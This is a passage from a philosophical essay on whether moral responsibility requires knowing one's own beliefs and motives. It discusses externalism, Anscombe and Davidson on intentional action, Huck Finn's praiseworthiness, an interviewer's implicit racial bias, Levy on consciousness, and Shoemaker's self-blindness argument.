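Jackman thinks beliefs are like acts in this respect. Suppose Eric never learned any chemistry and believes there is water in his bath. Water is H2O, so in one sense he believes there is H2O in his bath, but if a friend asked whether he believed this, he would not know what to answer.

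The puzzle comes from externalism about mental content, the view that what someone thinks depends partly on things outside him. Philosophers illustrate it with an imaginary liquid, XYZ, which seems exactly like water but is chemically different. If Eric had grown up where the rivers and taps held XYZ, the thoughts he expresses with the word "water" would have been about XYZ, even if everything had looked and tasted the same to him. Some externalists say other people's use of a word matters too. On their view, a man who complains of arthritis in his thigh has a belief about a disease of the joints, because that is what his doctor and neighbours mean by "arthritis".

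This seems to threaten self-knowledge. If facts about chemistry help determine what Eric thinks, and he does not know these facts, then he does not know everything about his own thoughts. Self-intimation, the thesis that people believe they have whatever beliefs and desires they have, would then fail for a reason unrelated to repression or self-deception.

Bilgrami had answered this worry in an earlier book, *Belief and Meaning* (1992). He accepts that things outside people help to determine what they think, but insists that we describe their thoughts in terms that fit the rest of what they believe. John Locke, who died long before anyone knew what water was made of, could believe that there was water in his bath but not that there was H2O in it. Bilgrami insists on this because people are answerable for whether their beliefs make sense together. If Eric denies that water is H2O, and we report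 him as believing that H2O is not H2O, we make him sound irrational when he only lacks some knowledge of chemistry.

Jackman replies that this reason supports a weaker rule. When judging how rational Eric is, we should describe his beliefs in terms he would recognise. But we also describe beliefs and intentions for other purposes. It is true, and worth knowing, that Oedipus intends to marry his mother, though he would be horrified to hear it put like that. Similarly, Eric did trigger an explosion, though this is no guide to his character. If Jackman is right, Eric believes there is H2O in his bath but does not know that he believes it.

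Bilgrami can accept this, because his argument requires people to know their beliefs and desires only so far as these matter to justified resentment. Jackman imagines a man who plans to drown a puppy in a tub. The man may not know whether his plan involves H2O or XYZ, but the puppy would drown in either, so his ignorance doesn't excuse him. Bilgrami can still claim that responsible agents must know the morally relevant aspects of their thoughts.

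That is still a strong claim. Ann's spite is morally relevant if anything in a person's mind is, so she would still have to know about it. Eric is ignorant of his own belief only because he is ignorant of chemistry, which he could correct with any encyclopedia. Ann could not have learned from any book about furniture, bookkeeping or employment law that she wanted to see Ben humbled. Externalism may well limit self-knowledge, but not in ways that matter much to resentment.

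### Ten carbon copies

Bilgrami's argument begins with the premise that responsible agents know what they are doing. Anscombe similarly held that if someone is doing something intentionally, he knows that he is doing it. She tested whether an action was intentional by asking the person why he was doing it. A man moving his arm up and down might say that he is pumping water. Asked why he is pumping water, he might say that he is poisoning the people in the house, whose water supply contains poison. But if he answers that question with "I was not aware I was doing that", he is not pumping water intentionally.

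Anscombe added that agents have this knowledge without observing themselves. Lam (2023), in *Dialectic Delicacies in Arguing for Agential Knowledge*, gives the example of Ellie, who is climbing a tree to save a cat. Onlookers have to watch her to learn what she is doing, but she does not have to watch herself. In support, Lam remarks that people "notice" that they are tapping a foot or crossing their legs, but do not "notice" what they are doing intentionally.

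The man's reply at the pump, "I didn't realise I was doing that", usually expresses a complete lack of awareness, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes. So the test shows at most that someone who acts intentionally has some awareness of what he is doing, and awareness can fall short of knowledge.

Davidson offered a counterexample to Anscombe's thesis. Suppose he is pressing hard on a sheet of paper to make ten legible carbon copies. He doesn't know, and isn't even confident, that the impression is reaching the bottom sheet. But he thinks that if it is, he is certainly making ten copies intentionally. Kneer reports in *Success and Knowledge in action* that philosophers almost universally rejected Anscombe's thesis because of this case.

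Two of Anscombe's defenders, Michael Thompson and Will Small, reply that whether the writer knows he is making ten copies depends on how many tries he has (Kirley 2022, *Intentional Action, Know-how, and Lucky Success*). Normally, a writer who finds that only six copies have come out will take them away and write on the remaining sheets. He can know all along that he is making ten copies, just as someone can know that she is driving to a friend's house even while she is taking a wrong turn. If he has only one try, he does not know that he is making ten, but Thompson and Small say his success would then be like winning a lottery, which nobody does intentionally.

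The first half of this reply is convincing. It also answers Kneer's other objection, that nobody can know they will succeed while the outcome is still unsettled. The writer knows that he is making ten copies, which can be true even if he never finishes.

The second half is weaker, because it treats surprising success as luck. Kirley describes a dancer who has managed a difficult move in practice but is so nervous at the recital that she badly overestimates her chance of failing. If she succeeds, she does so intentionally, because she knows how to do the move. A gambler who wins at dice with the odds in his favour is not surprised, yet he does not win intentionally.

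Shepherd and Carter (2023), in *Knowledge, Practical Knowledge, and Intentional Action*, make a similar point with baseball. In 2003 Albert Pujols got a hit in about 36 per cent of his official turns at bat, compared with 26 per cent for the average player. His hits came from practice and control, and Shepherd and Carter think he got many of them intentionally. But he failed so often that he could hardly have known, as he swung, that he was getting a hit.

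Davidson himself accepted a weaker version of Anscombe's claim, on which the agent must know what he is doing under at least one description under which he does it intentionally. The copier knows that he is writing, and Pujols knows that he is swinging a bat. The weaker version is much harder to refute, but it is too weak to settle questions of blame, since Eric met its requirement just by knowing that he was turning on a light.

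An agent can be to blame, however, without knowing that his act will have the feature that makes it wrong, as the case of Dorfman and his arsenic showed. Bilgrami's premise survives if we loosen it slightly, to require only that the agent believe or intend that his act will have that feature. The same change would not help Ann meet a requirement about motives, because she neither believes nor suspects that she is acting out of spite.

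### A dog in a hot car

People also blame one another for things they neither intended nor had in mind. Montminy describes a driver called Shasta who has been driving for more than ten hours. Her eyelids droop and her head nods, but she wants to get home and keeps going. She falls asleep and hits another car. She is to blame for the collision because she is to blame for deciding to drive on when she knew she was sleepy. If responsibility required awareness at the time of the collision, she would have an excuse, because she was asleep. Philosophers call tracing blame back to an earlier decision like this "tracing". If Eric had found a note on the mat warning him about the switch and had thrown it away unread, we might trace his blame in the same way.

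Eric may not have realised that the note might be important. If so, his ignorance of the bomb came from earlier ignorance, and we have to ask whether he was to blame for that, and so on. Gideon Rosen, Michael Zimmerman and Levy have argued that this regress can end only in a choice that the agent consciously believed to be wrong when she made it. They accept that much ordinary blame is therefore unwarranted, since few careless people have ever made such a choice.

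This is about as strict as theories of what wrongdoers must know get, and it still does not require them to know their own minds well. Rosen thinks it is very hard to tell whether anyone has made such a choice, because of the opacity of the mind, including "one's own mind". As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, someone who acts against her firm judgement is easy to confuse with someone who talks herself out of it at the last moment. Rosen therefore seems to allow that a person can be to blame because of a conscious choice even if she cannot say afterwards whether she made it.

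A case by George Sher is a problem for tracing. On a hot day, Alessandra leaves the family dog, Sheba, in the car while she fetches her children from school. This has never taken long. But today she finds a muddle about misbehaviour and an ill-judged punishment, which takes several hours to sort out, and she forgets the dog. When she gets back, Sheba is unconscious. Alessandra did nothing wrong by leaving Sheba for what should have been a few minutes, and she had no reason to expect the delay, so we cannot trace her blame to an earlier bad choice. She was not indifferent to the dog either.

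Sher thinks she is still to blame, because she could and should have remembered. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls views like his "capacitarian". On these views, someone who has the ability and opportunity to be aware of a danger can be to blame for overlooking it, even if she never chose to take a risk.

The main difficulty is that people cannot remember things at will. Levy objects that if Alessandra had no control over whether she thought of Sheba, then whether she did was a matter of chance, and it is unreasonable to expect people to do what depends on chance. It is also hard to say whether she was capable of remembering. If she would nearly always forget the dog in a commotion like this, it is doubtful that she could have remembered in the sense that matters.

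Levy and Matthew Talbert suggest that people blame Alessandra only because things turned out badly, which leads them to assume that she did not care enough. Samuel Murray and colleagues found evidence against this when they tested judgements about forgetting. Whether the forgetful person had had an adequate opportunity to remember mattered most to participants, and how much she cared mattered less. This does not show that blaming Alessandra is fair, but it makes the blame harder to dismiss as a simple misreading of her feelings.

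Tracing gives the right answer about Shasta, but the wrong one about Alessandra unless she is blameless, which her children might dispute.

### From acts to motives

If Sher is right, people can be responsible for things they do not know they are doing, and Bilgrami's premise is false as a general claim. But the necessity claim could still be true. No belief-desire pair led Alessandra to leave Sheba in the heat, so there was none for her to overlook. Bilgrami could say that he is concerned only with what people do for reasons, which excludes forgetting. He would then have to explain why people who act for reasons must know their reasons, when people who forget can be to blame without even knowing what they are doing.

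Eric's innocence, like the case of the arsenic in the sugar, does not support Bilgrami's view. Eric knew that he touched the switch in order to see. He has an excuse because he was mistaken about the world, and his knowledge of his own motives does not affect that excuse. To test whether responsibility also requires knowledge of motives, we need agents who, like Ann, know the relevant facts about their acts but are wrong about their reasons.

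Some accounts of action seem to join the two kinds of knowledge. Aristotle thought that to act voluntarily one must know what one is doing, to whom, and why. But his example of a mistake about why is someone who wrongly thinks that his act will keep another person safe. Like the grandfather's mistake, this is a mistake about what the act will achieve.

Anscombe's view comes closer to what Bilgrami needs. Speaks (2004), in *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31*, takes her to hold that someone who acts intentionally knows without observation what she is doing and why. If this were true, Ann could not have reported Ben intentionally without knowing her motive. Speaks objects that people may do something intentionally while deceiving themselves about why, and he sees no way to answer this objection. Ann's case supports him, since she went to her employer intentionally but was wrong about why.

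Lam's remark about noticing also suggests that the two kinds of knowledge differ. Ellie does not notice that she is saving a cat. Someone writing a sympathetic letter to a friend knows from the first line that she is writing a letter, but she may well notice halfway down the page that she is doing it mainly to show how sympathetic she is.

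## Huckleberry Finn and the biased interviewer: motives the agent would deny

The letter-writer and Ann both thought their motives were better than they were. Huck, in Mark Twain's *Huckleberry Finn* (1884), makes the opposite mistake. He is travelling down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. Like everyone in his town, Huck believes that helping a slave escape is stealing from the owner. Jim's owner, Miss Watson, has never harmed Huck, and he feels so guilty about wronging her that he decides to turn Jim in. He sets off in a canoe and meets two men hunting for runaway slaves, but he can't bring himself to tell them about Jim. He says that the man on the raft is white, and he keeps them from looking by making them think there is smallpox on board.

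Huck takes no credit for this. He thinks he knew what was right but was too weak to do it, and says he "hadn't the spunk of a rabbit". Readers tend to think better of him than he does of himself. If they are right and Huck did not know what moved him, the necessity claim is false, because it covers praise as well as blame.

### What Huck responds to

In *Moral Worth*, the philosopher Nomy Arpaly argues that Huck deserves praise. She separates whether an act is right from how much credit the agent deserves for it. Kant imagined a grocer who charges fair prices because a reputation for honesty is good for business. The grocer does the right thing, but nobody particularly admires him for it, because his reason has nothing to do with what makes fair prices right. Arpaly concludes that people deserve praise for a right act if they do it for the reasons that make it right, and that they deserve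 more praise the more they care about those reasons.

Wanting to do the right thing is not enough. Arpaly describes an extremist, Ron, who would like to kill a woman named Tamara but refrains because she is Jewish and he believes it is wrong to kill Jews. He sees nothing wrong in general with killing people. Ron wants to do right, and he does, but only by luck, because his reason for sparing Tamara is a fact about her that has no moral importance.

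Arpaly thinks Huck is moved by something that matters, though he believes it doesn't. Jim talks like Huck and shares his superstitions, and on the raft Huck gradually comes to see him as a person much like himself. At one point Huck surprises himself by apologising to Jim. He is bad at abstract argument, so he never concludes that slavery is wrong, but he can't betray Jim because of how he sees him. Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder call this "inverse akrasia". Akrasia is Greek for acting against one's better judgement, and in inverse akrasia the act is better than the judgement it goes against.

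Arpaly denies that every soft-hearted impulse deserves praise. If Jim had affected Huck only as a kitten's big eyes affect people, Huck would not have been acting for a reason. A passing good motive also deserves little praise. Joseph Goebbels complained of attacks of compassion for the Nazis' victims, which he blamed on tiredness and usually overcame easily. Suppose that one evening he was too tired to overcome one and let a Jewish acquaintance leave Germany. Even if his reason was the same as Huck's, he would deserve hardly any credit, because he cared so little about it. Huck, by contrast, cares enough to help Jim even when he is wide awake and trying not to help him.

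These verdicts rest on a quality-of-will theory, which holds that praise is a response to good will and blame is a response to ill will or a lack of good will. The theory comes from Strawson's remark that people mind the attitude an action shows. In another of Arpaly's examples, Jeanne is rude to Joseph and hurts him. If she comes from a place where "shut up" is an ordinary thing to say, the hurt is an accident. She is to blame if she is letting off steam after a long day and doesn't care how he takes it, and more to blame if she enjoys hurting people.

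According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, quality-of-will theorists usually require an agent to be aware of what she is doing and its probable consequences, but they do not require her to believe that it is right or wrong. They disagree about whether she must notice the features that make it right or wrong, and Arpaly thinks she need not. On her view, people can act for a reason without knowing that they act for it, just as they can believe something without believing that they believe it. Her view denies both self-intimation and the necessity claim.

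### Which part of his motive Huck misses

Arpaly says that Huck knows neither that his reasons are the right ones nor that he is acting on them. Only the second kind of ignorance bears on the necessity claim. A boy could want to save his friend, know that he wanted to, and think the wish disgraceful. His mistake would be about morality rather than about his own desires, so Bilgrami could praise him and still hold the necessity claim.

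Arpaly describes such a person in a newer paper, also called *Moral Worth*. Ted says he may not be a moral guy, because he drinks, gambles and doesn't even mind that his brother is gay. He says he cares that people should not be miserable and that his friends should be happy. When his friend Clarissa has a crisis, he buys her a drink to help her relax and talk, though he thinks drinking is immoral. He acts for the reason that makes his act right, can say what that reason is, and is mistaken only about ethics.

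Much of the dispute about Huck is about people like Ted. Sliwa (2016) argues that an act has moral worth only if the agent knows that it is right and does it partly for that reason. Michael Zimmerman even thinks that Huck is to blame, since he did what he believed to be wrong. If either is right, Huck deserves no praise, so he is not a counterexample to the necessity claim. But he would be denied praise because of his beliefs about slavery and property. Neither philosopher says that he had to know his own motives, so neither supports Bilgrami's claim.

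It is harder to say whether Huck is also unaware of the motive itself. On Arpaly's reading, he believes that Jim is a person like him, and this belief is part of what made him lie, but he has not become aware of it. If someone asked him why he lied, he would say that he was weak. Weakness may explain why he didn't keep his resolution, but it doesn't identify the motive that overcame it. On this reading, Huck does threaten the necessity claim.

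In *Moral Blindsight and Huckleberry Finn*, Holton coins the term "moral blindsight" for acting on a moral reason without any awareness of doing so. The name comes from blindsight, in which, as textbooks describe it, people respond to objects that they say they cannot see. Holton doubts that Twain's Huck has moral blindsight, and finds little sign of it in the book. Twain read the episode aloud on a world tour that began in 1895, and his notes describe it as a collision between "a sound heart & a deformed conscience". In the version he read, Huck says as he paddles away that he couldn't tell whether he was doing right or wrong. In a passage written for the South African part of the tour, Huck turns on his conscience and complains that it would have kept him awake for a week whichever choice he had made.

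The complaint is good evidence of what Huck believes, because a person can feel guilty only by standards he has somehow taken in. If Huck expects to feel guilty for betraying Jim, he must already have some sense that doing so would be wrong. Holton therefore sees him as torn between two moral views, one from his upbringing and one from his friendship with Jim.

Holton also gives a general reason to expect that people seldom hide good motives from themselves. Most people want to think well of themselves, so they have an incentive to notice when they act for a good reason. It is not clear what Huck would gain from overlooking his decency, whereas Ann had something to gain from not noticing her spite. Holton examines two more supposed cases, the Greek warrior Neoptolemus in Sophocles' *Philoctetes* and Oskar Schindler, who saved Jewish workers from the Nazis. He argues that both men understood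 well enough why they acted.

Arpaly has replied to such readings that her argument does not depend on Twain's text. This is not very satisfying as moral psychology, which should tell us how people actually are, but it is a fair answer to the necessity claim, because a single possible case of justified praise for an unknown motive would refute a claim about every responsible action. Holton grants that moral blindsight is possible, and defends the possibility against Zoë Johnson King, who argues that anyone who has no idea she is doing a certain kind of thing does it by accident. To turn right, a cyclist first steers briefly to the left, which makes the bicycle lean. Most cyclists have no idea that they do this, but they do it every time, and not by accident.

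Changing the story, however, may not change readers' admiration for Huck. Holton points out that they have come to like him over many pages, and that it is hard to tell which of his qualities they are responding to. Readers who are told that Huck has no inkling of his motive may still be admiring the original Huck, who half understood it.

Arpaly mentions in passing a case with fewer complications than Huck's. Lisa cares deeply about Todd, though she may believe she shouldn't, or may be unaware that she does. Suppose that Todd falls ill and Lisa drives forty miles at night to bring him his medicine. She tells her friends, and believes, that she would have done it for anyone, but she wouldn't have. She did it because she still loves him. Lisa has spent a year getting over him, which gives her a reason to overlook this, so Holton's point about flattering motives does not make her ignorance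 surprising. Todd is grateful for the medicine, and if he learned why she came, he would hardly conclude that his gratitude had been a mistake. Lisa's case is stronger evidence against Bilgrami's view than Huck's is.

### The interviewer's marks

Grace interviews applicants for a job managing a hospital department. Marcus, who is black, and Oliver, who is white, answer her questions equally well. She gives Oliver eight out of ten for leadership and Marcus six, and explains that Oliver had more presence. In fact, Marcus's race lowered his mark, and he would have got an eight for the same answers if he had been white. If a colleague suggested this, Grace would be appalled and would sincerely deny it.

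Psychologists call a bias like this implicit, because it works without the person acknowledging it. King and Carruthers (2022), in *Responsibility and Consciousness*, distinguish negative feelings towards a group from stereotypes about it, such as "men are leaders". Results from tests of implicit bias often differ from what people say about their attitudes, and they seem to predict some behaviour, though how much is disputed. One review of many studies found only minor effects, and its critics replied that minor effects add up over time and across large groups. Grace's two points may therefore exaggerate the effect, but an employer who interviews thousands of people could do a good deal of harm with a smaller deduction.

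Ann's spite is a desire, but it is not obvious that Grace's bias is a desire or a belief, even though Grace also seems like someone who would disown what moved her. Grace wants to appoint the best leader and believes that Oliver would be a better one than Marcus. This desire and belief explain her marks, and she knows that she has them and acted on them. Perhaps the bias only distorted her impression of Marcus. If so, she is wrong about where her belief came from, but not about which belief she acted on. The necessity claim does not require people to know where their beliefs come from, so Bilgrami could then blame Grace without contradicting himself.

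He could not do so if the bias is itself a belief. Peter Carruthers thinks that implicit stereotypes are ordinary generalisations like "mosquitoes bite", which people accept even if they know that only female mosquitoes do. People who have picked up the stereotype that women aren't leaders hold it in the same way, but they are much less likely to agree with it aloud, because many of them want to be fair to women and to seem fair. If Carruthers is right, Grace may believe that black men aren't leaders, rely on that belief when she judges Marcus, and not believe that she has it.

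In support, King and Carruthers cite evidence that tests of implicit bias and people's own statements agree more closely when people must answer quickly or are busy with another mental task. We would expect this if people normally held back a belief they were ashamed of, but also if a mere association slipped out whenever they were too busy to correct it. So the evidence does not settle whether Grace has a biased belief or only an association.

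The bias might instead be hostility. *implicit bias vs implicit malice* (2009), a post on a philosophy blog, argues against treating all unconscious attitudes alike. It accepts that ordinary implicit bias may not be blameworthy, but describes someone who professes tolerance and has a deep, unconscious hatred of other races. If the hatred leads him to racist acts against his better judgement, the post argues, he is surely to blame, just as Huck deserves praise. Arpaly likewise compares Huck with people of liberal opinions who cross the road when someone of another race appears.

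If Grace is hostile, she shows ill will, and a quality-of-will theorist would blame her for the same reason Krista Lawlor would blame Ann. If she instead judges Marcus by a distorted standard, it is much less clear what she shows. She may lack concern for him, or she may be as concerned as anyone could wish and have misjudged him.

### Awareness of what makes an act wrong

In *Consciousness and Moral Responsibility*, Neil Levy argues that people are responsible for an action only if they are conscious of some of the facts that give it its moral significance (quoted in Caruso 2015, *Précis of Neil Levy's Consciousness and Moral Responsibility*). He would therefore excuse Grace in all of these cases, provided she really has no idea of those facts.

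Levy starts from the "global workspace" theory, on which information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many systems at once, including those for planning, deciding, remembering and speaking. Unconscious information reaches fewer of them. Levy concludes that Grace's control over her marks is limited, because she cannot adjust them to allow for a fact that never reaches her planning and reasoning. Levy also concludes that the marks express only part of her, because the bias affected them without being weighed against her belief in equality. If it had been, the rest of her attitudes would have overridden it.

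Levy requires only that the agent could easily call the relevant fact to mind, in response to many ordinary cues, and that it is guiding what she does. She need not be thinking about it as she acts. He describes a woman who has forgotten her wedding anniversary and arranged to see friends. As she dresses, she picks out the necklace her husband gave her on their first anniversary. Some part of her evidently knows what day it is. But she has walked past the wedding photographs all week without remembering, so the information is not easy for her to retrieve. Levy thinks the choice of necklace does not make her responsible for forgetting.

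This requirement differs from Bilgrami's. Levy requires the agent to know the facts that make her act right or wrong, which are usually facts about the world. Ann knew that her report would hurt Ben over a mistake he had already put right, so Levy's thesis does not excuse her for hurting him, whatever she failed to notice about her spite. Eric knew that he wanted light and that he believed the switch would provide it, so he meets Bilgrami's requirement, but he fails Levy's because he did not know about the bomb.

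Grace's marks are wrong because race lowered one of them, which is a fact about her own mind, so in her case the requirements nearly coincide. But she could still meet one without the other. Suppose she rereads her notes that evening, sees that Marcus answered as well as Oliver, and leaves the marks as they are because the forms are already in the envelope. She doesn't know why she marked him down, but she knows the marks are unfair to him, so Levy can hold her responsible for sending them.

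Levy accepts that, on his view, people are responsible less often than they think. Caruso, who agrees that responsibility requires consciousness, argues that Levy should be even more sceptical. Gertler objects that Bilgrami counts too few acts as responsible. That objection therefore applies to Levy too, although Levy's requirement would excuse fewer people like Ann than Bilgrami's would.

### Whether the bias is really hers

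Levy directs his point about self-expression at philosophers who think people are responsible for what expresses their "real self". Faraci and Shoemaker (2010), in *Insanity, Deep Selves, and Moral Responsibility*, explain the idea's appeal with the example of a kleptomaniac. She steals because she wants to, but the desire is alien to her, so it seems wrong to treat the theft as fully her own. Harry Frankfurt located the real self in the desires a person wants to be moved by, and Gary Watson located it in her values.

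If these accounts are right, Grace's bias is not part of her real self, because she would reject it. But Huck would also reject his sympathy for Jim, so a theory that excuses Grace for this reason must also deny Huck credit for helping Jim.

*Inverse enkrasia and the real self* describes a family of views that avoids this result. On these views, the real self consists of what a person truly values and cares about, even if she has never endorsed it and is unaware of it. Huck therefore deserves praise. Whether Grace deserves blame depends on whether her bias is part of what she cares about, which is the question we started with. The paper concludes that philosophers who think praise and blame respond to quality of will should stop talking about real selves, and Grace's case makes that advice somewhat appealing.

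The Philosophers' Magazine review *Consciousness and Moral Responsibility, by Neil Levy* suggests a better reply to Levy. Many unconscious attitudes could become conscious if the person's other attitudes called for it. Someone who cared enough about equality would bring his biases to mind and examine them, so we learn something about him when he doesn't. This is plausible for a man who has laughed off three complaints, but less so for Grace, who might care a great deal about equality and still be unable to see a pattern in two interviews that would show up only in two hundred.

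King and Carruthers develop a similar reply in more detail. They begin with sleepwalking, which looks like a strong case for Levy. In 1987 a Canadian called Kenneth Parks drove 23 kilometres in his sleep, assaulted his father-in-law and stabbed his mother-in-law. He got on well with both, and a jury acquitted him. King and Carruthers suggest that he was not responsible because what he did reflected nothing that he valued, rather than because he was unconscious of what he was doing. Most of the brain regions used for evaluating and deciding are inactive during sleepwalking.

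Most unconscious processes are different. According to King and Carruthers, the brain continually assesses things that a person is not attending to and compares them with her goals and values. This is why someone deep in conversation at a party will hear her own name from across the room. They suggest that something similar happened to Levy's forgetful wife. The date on the calendar may well have activated her knowledge of the anniversary, which failed to reach consciousness because she unconsciously rated it as less important than her plans with friends. If so, her husband has some reason to feel hurt. They add that one lapse does not show that she cares too little about him, since she may have had a dreadful week at work.

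King and Carruthers think Grace can be to blame too. Disliking black people is a way of evaluating them, even if the feeling works much like a dislike of broccoli. And no single association between ideas could produce a hiring decision by itself, because such decisions involve many other thoughts, a lot of them conscious. An interviewer who rejects a qualified candidate out of dislike, or because she wrongly thinks he lacks leadership, has misjudged him, and King and Carruthers think it is reasonable to blame her for that. They would blame her less than an interviewer who decides on reflection that he wants no black people in his company.

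Grace's misjudgement of Marcus is not enough to make her blameworthy. If the interview had been a video call, and a faulty microphone had made Marcus sound hesitant, Grace would have misjudged him just as badly, and nobody would have blamed her. King and Carruthers show that an unconscious process can still contain a person's own evaluations. This is a good answer to Levy's argument about self-expression, as long as the bias is an evaluation. It does not answer his argument about control, because Grace cannot correct for a dislike she is unaware of, just as she could not correct for an unnoticed fault in the microphone.

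In an earlier exchange with Levy, King and Carruthers argued in *Moral Responsibility and Consciousness* that theories of responsibility should not assume that there are any conscious attitudes, since scientists might discover that there are none. Levy replied in *A Role for Consciousness After All* (2012) that it doesn't matter how people become aware of their attitudes. The attitudes they are aware of still work differently from the others, and becoming aware of an attitude changes what people do. This seems right, and it means that Levy doesn't need the special first-person knowledge that Bilgrami wants. Grace would be sufficiently aware of her bias even if she learned of it from a spreadsheet of her past marks.

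### What one can ask of Grace

Hieronymi (2013), in *Reflection and Responsibility*, rejects the assumption that people are responsible because they can inspect and control themselves. Changing oneself after reflection is itself something one does, so it cannot explain why people are responsible for what they do. She proposes that responsible mental activity consists in settling questions. Grace has settled the question of who would make the better leader. Marcus can ask for her reasons, and "presence" is a poor one, whatever caused her to think of it.

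Hieronymi also observes that people answer for many things besides their intentional acts, such as a misbehaving dog or worn-out brakes, because these are within their control and theirs to look after. An interviewer must look after the marks she gives in the same way. Grace could score each answer before forming an overall impression, or ask a colleague to mark a transcript with the names removed. A driver can know that brakes wear out without suspecting his own. Likewise, Grace only has to know that interviewers are often biased to see the need for these precautions, even if she has detected no bias in herself.

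This is probably the fairest complaint against most real interviewers, and Bilgrami can accept it. If Grace skipped the precautions to save time, and knew that this was her reason, he can blame her for skipping them and therefore for the marks. He cannot accept that she is also to blame for the attitude that lowered the marks if it is a belief or desire she did not know she had.

How much one may blame Grace for the attitude also depends on what blame involves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces much of the dispute over awareness to two ideas of responsibility. On the first, blaming Grace means finding a fault in her that her act reveals. On the second, it means holding her to a demand, so it matters whether she could reasonably have been expected to meet it. Matthew Talbert holds that people can be to blame for contempt they could not reasonably have been expected to avoid. William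 FitzPatrick objects that people don't deserve harsh treatment unless it was reasonable to expect better of them.

If blame is only finding fault, it may require very little self-knowledge. In *Moral Agency*, Nailer (2022) builds on Arpaly's work to describe a basic kind of moral agent, who only needs to be capable of desires about what others think and feel. Such agents deserve praise and blame as attitudes, which need not involve punishment. Nailer does not require them to know what they are doing, and tentatively concludes that children reach this stage at about eighteen months. But Bilgrami's claim is about resentment, and few people would resent an eighteen-month-old. Marcus may conclude that there is something wrong with how Grace sees black people and still wonder whether he ought to be angry with her.

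### How unaware biased people are

So far we have assumed that Grace has no idea of her bias. In *Implicit Bias, Moods, and Moral Responsibility*, Madva argues that real people are seldom so ignorant. He says recent studies consistently suggest that people are aware of their implicit biases, though often only partly and in ways they find hard to put into words. He compares biases with moods. A man in a foul mood may not think "I am in a foul mood", but he may notice that everyone seems unusually stupid today. Madva concludes that responsibility comes in degrees, and that people are at least partly responsible for their biases because they are partly aware of them.

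This helps Bilgrami, who also allows for degrees. If Grace felt slightly uneasy when Marcus walked in, and put it out of her mind, then even on Bilgrami's view Marcus may resent her a little. But someone can know she has a bias without knowing that it affected a particular decision. Grace might correctly predict her score on a test of implicit bias and still be sure that she marked Marcus fairly. Her prediction might not even rest on self-knowledge, since she could base it on what people of her age and background are usually like. The weaker reading of the necessity claim requires only that Grace know she has the attitude. Partial awareness of a general tendency falls well short of the stronger reading, which requires her to know that the attitude lowered Marcus's mark.

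### What ordinary judgements can settle

People do not treat unawareness consistently. King and Carruthers note that "I didn't see you there" excuses bumping into someone in a corridor, but that people feel guilty about forgetting a friend's birthday. Sometimes unawareness makes things worse, as when people take a thoughtless remark to show what the speaker is really like.

Surveys can show when philosophers are wrong about what "we" would say. Susan Wolf described JoJo, the son of a sadistic dictator, who grows up admiring his father and comes to torture people on a whim as his father did. She thought it doubtful at best that anyone would hold him responsible, since his upbringing had left him unable to tell right from wrong. Faraci and Shoemaker tested this claim with students at Bowling Green State University. Each student read one version of the story and rated how blameworthy JoJo was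 from 1 to 7, where 4 meant "somewhat blameworthy".

When the story did not mention JoJo's childhood, the average rating was 5.8, and half of the students gave him a 7. When it said he had grown up under his father's influence in a country cut off from the outside world, the average was 4.77. The difference was statistically significant, but the students still blamed JoJo more than somewhat, contrary to what Wolf had assumed.

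JoJo is the reverse of Huck. He does wrong and thinks it is right, and he knows exactly what he wants. So the experiment is about moral ignorance, and even on that subject it is hard to interpret, because the two stories differ in JoJo's childhood as well as in what he could have known. Pity may account for part of the one-point drop in blame. A test of Grace's case would need stories identical except for whether the interviewer knew of her bias. To test Bilgrami's claim in particular, the stories would also have to keep fixed whether she knew that her marks were unfair. Otherwise a drop in blame might only show that people agree with Levy.

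Even a perfect experiment would not show whether the blame was justified. King and Carruthers discuss a finding by Joshua Shepherd that people's judgements of responsibility depend partly on whether they think the agent has conscious experiences. They reply that even if most people thought consciousness necessary for responsibility, that would not make it so. The opposite finding would not settle the question either. Bilgrami grants that people often resent those who do not know their own minds, so a survey that found this would not surprise him.

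Surveys are more useful when they show what people's blame depends on. If blame for bias turned out to depend on whether the interviewer had a fair chance to notice it, we would have a possible reason for blame to examine, and a better one than most. The finding would not prove that blame should depend on fair opportunity.

Participants may also refuse to believe the story, as people may with Ann's. Holton wonders whether people respond instead to the most similar real case when a fictional one is too unrealistic. If Madva is right about the evidence, real interviewers like the one in the story usually have some inkling of their bias.

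## A rational person who cannot detect her own beliefs

Grace could learn of her bias only the way a colleague could, from a record of her marks. Imagine a man, George, in this position with all his beliefs. He knows what a belief is, reasons as well as anyone, and forms beliefs in the usual way. But to find out whether he believes that it is raining, he has to watch what he does or ask a scientist to examine his brain. The American philosopher Sydney Shoemaker (not the Shoemaker who asked students about JoJo) called such a person "self-blind" and argued that nobody could be like this.

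If he was right, there may be another argument for the necessity claim. Ann's case makes Bilgrami's argument from responsibility to self-knowledge doubtful. But if rationality guaranteed self-knowledge, and only rational people were responsible, then responsible people would know their own minds whatever we thought about resentment.

Shoemaker himself was arguing against the theory that people have an "inner sense", a mechanism that detects their beliefs much as their eyes detect tomatoes. Byrne and Paul (2015) explain in *Shoemaker on self-blindness* that blind people are as rational and intelligent as anyone else and merely lack one way of detecting things. An inner sense could presumably fail in the same way without affecting the rest of a person's mind. So if someone like George is impossible, the inner-sense theory seems to be false.

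### "It is raining, but I don't believe it"

The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that it is absurd to assert "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is," even though the sentence does not contradict itself. It can rain without the speaker believing it, and there is nothing odd about saying of someone else, "It is raining, but Nigel doesn't believe it."

George, who is self-blind, might say "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." He might see rain through the window, notice that he is behaving like a man who expects a dry day, and report both facts. We would then doubt that he was rational. But Shoemaker thinks that a rational George would see that such sentences are improper and avoid them. He would also work out that he should answer "Do you believe that it is raining?" in the same way as "Is it raining?" Nothing he said or did would then reveal that he was self-blind. But if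 a self-blind man would behave exactly like everyone else, perhaps everyone is self-blind. Shoemaker thinks this is absurd, and concludes that George knows what he believes after all.

Not everyone thinks it is absurd. According to *We Are Not All ‘Self‐Blind’*, the psychologist Alison Gopnik and the philosopher Peter Carruthers hold that people generally learn about their own attitudes by the kind of inference they use on other people, in which case George is not unusual.

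Byrne and Paul doubt that George could always hide that he cannot detect his own beliefs. Suppose the cat has come in wet and rain was forecast, so George concludes that it is raining. He also notices that he is leaving without an umbrella, carrying important papers that rain would ruin. If he saw a neighbour do this, he would conclude that she did not believe it was raining. His evidence therefore supports both halves of Moore's sentence, and he will be puzzled in a way that other people never are.

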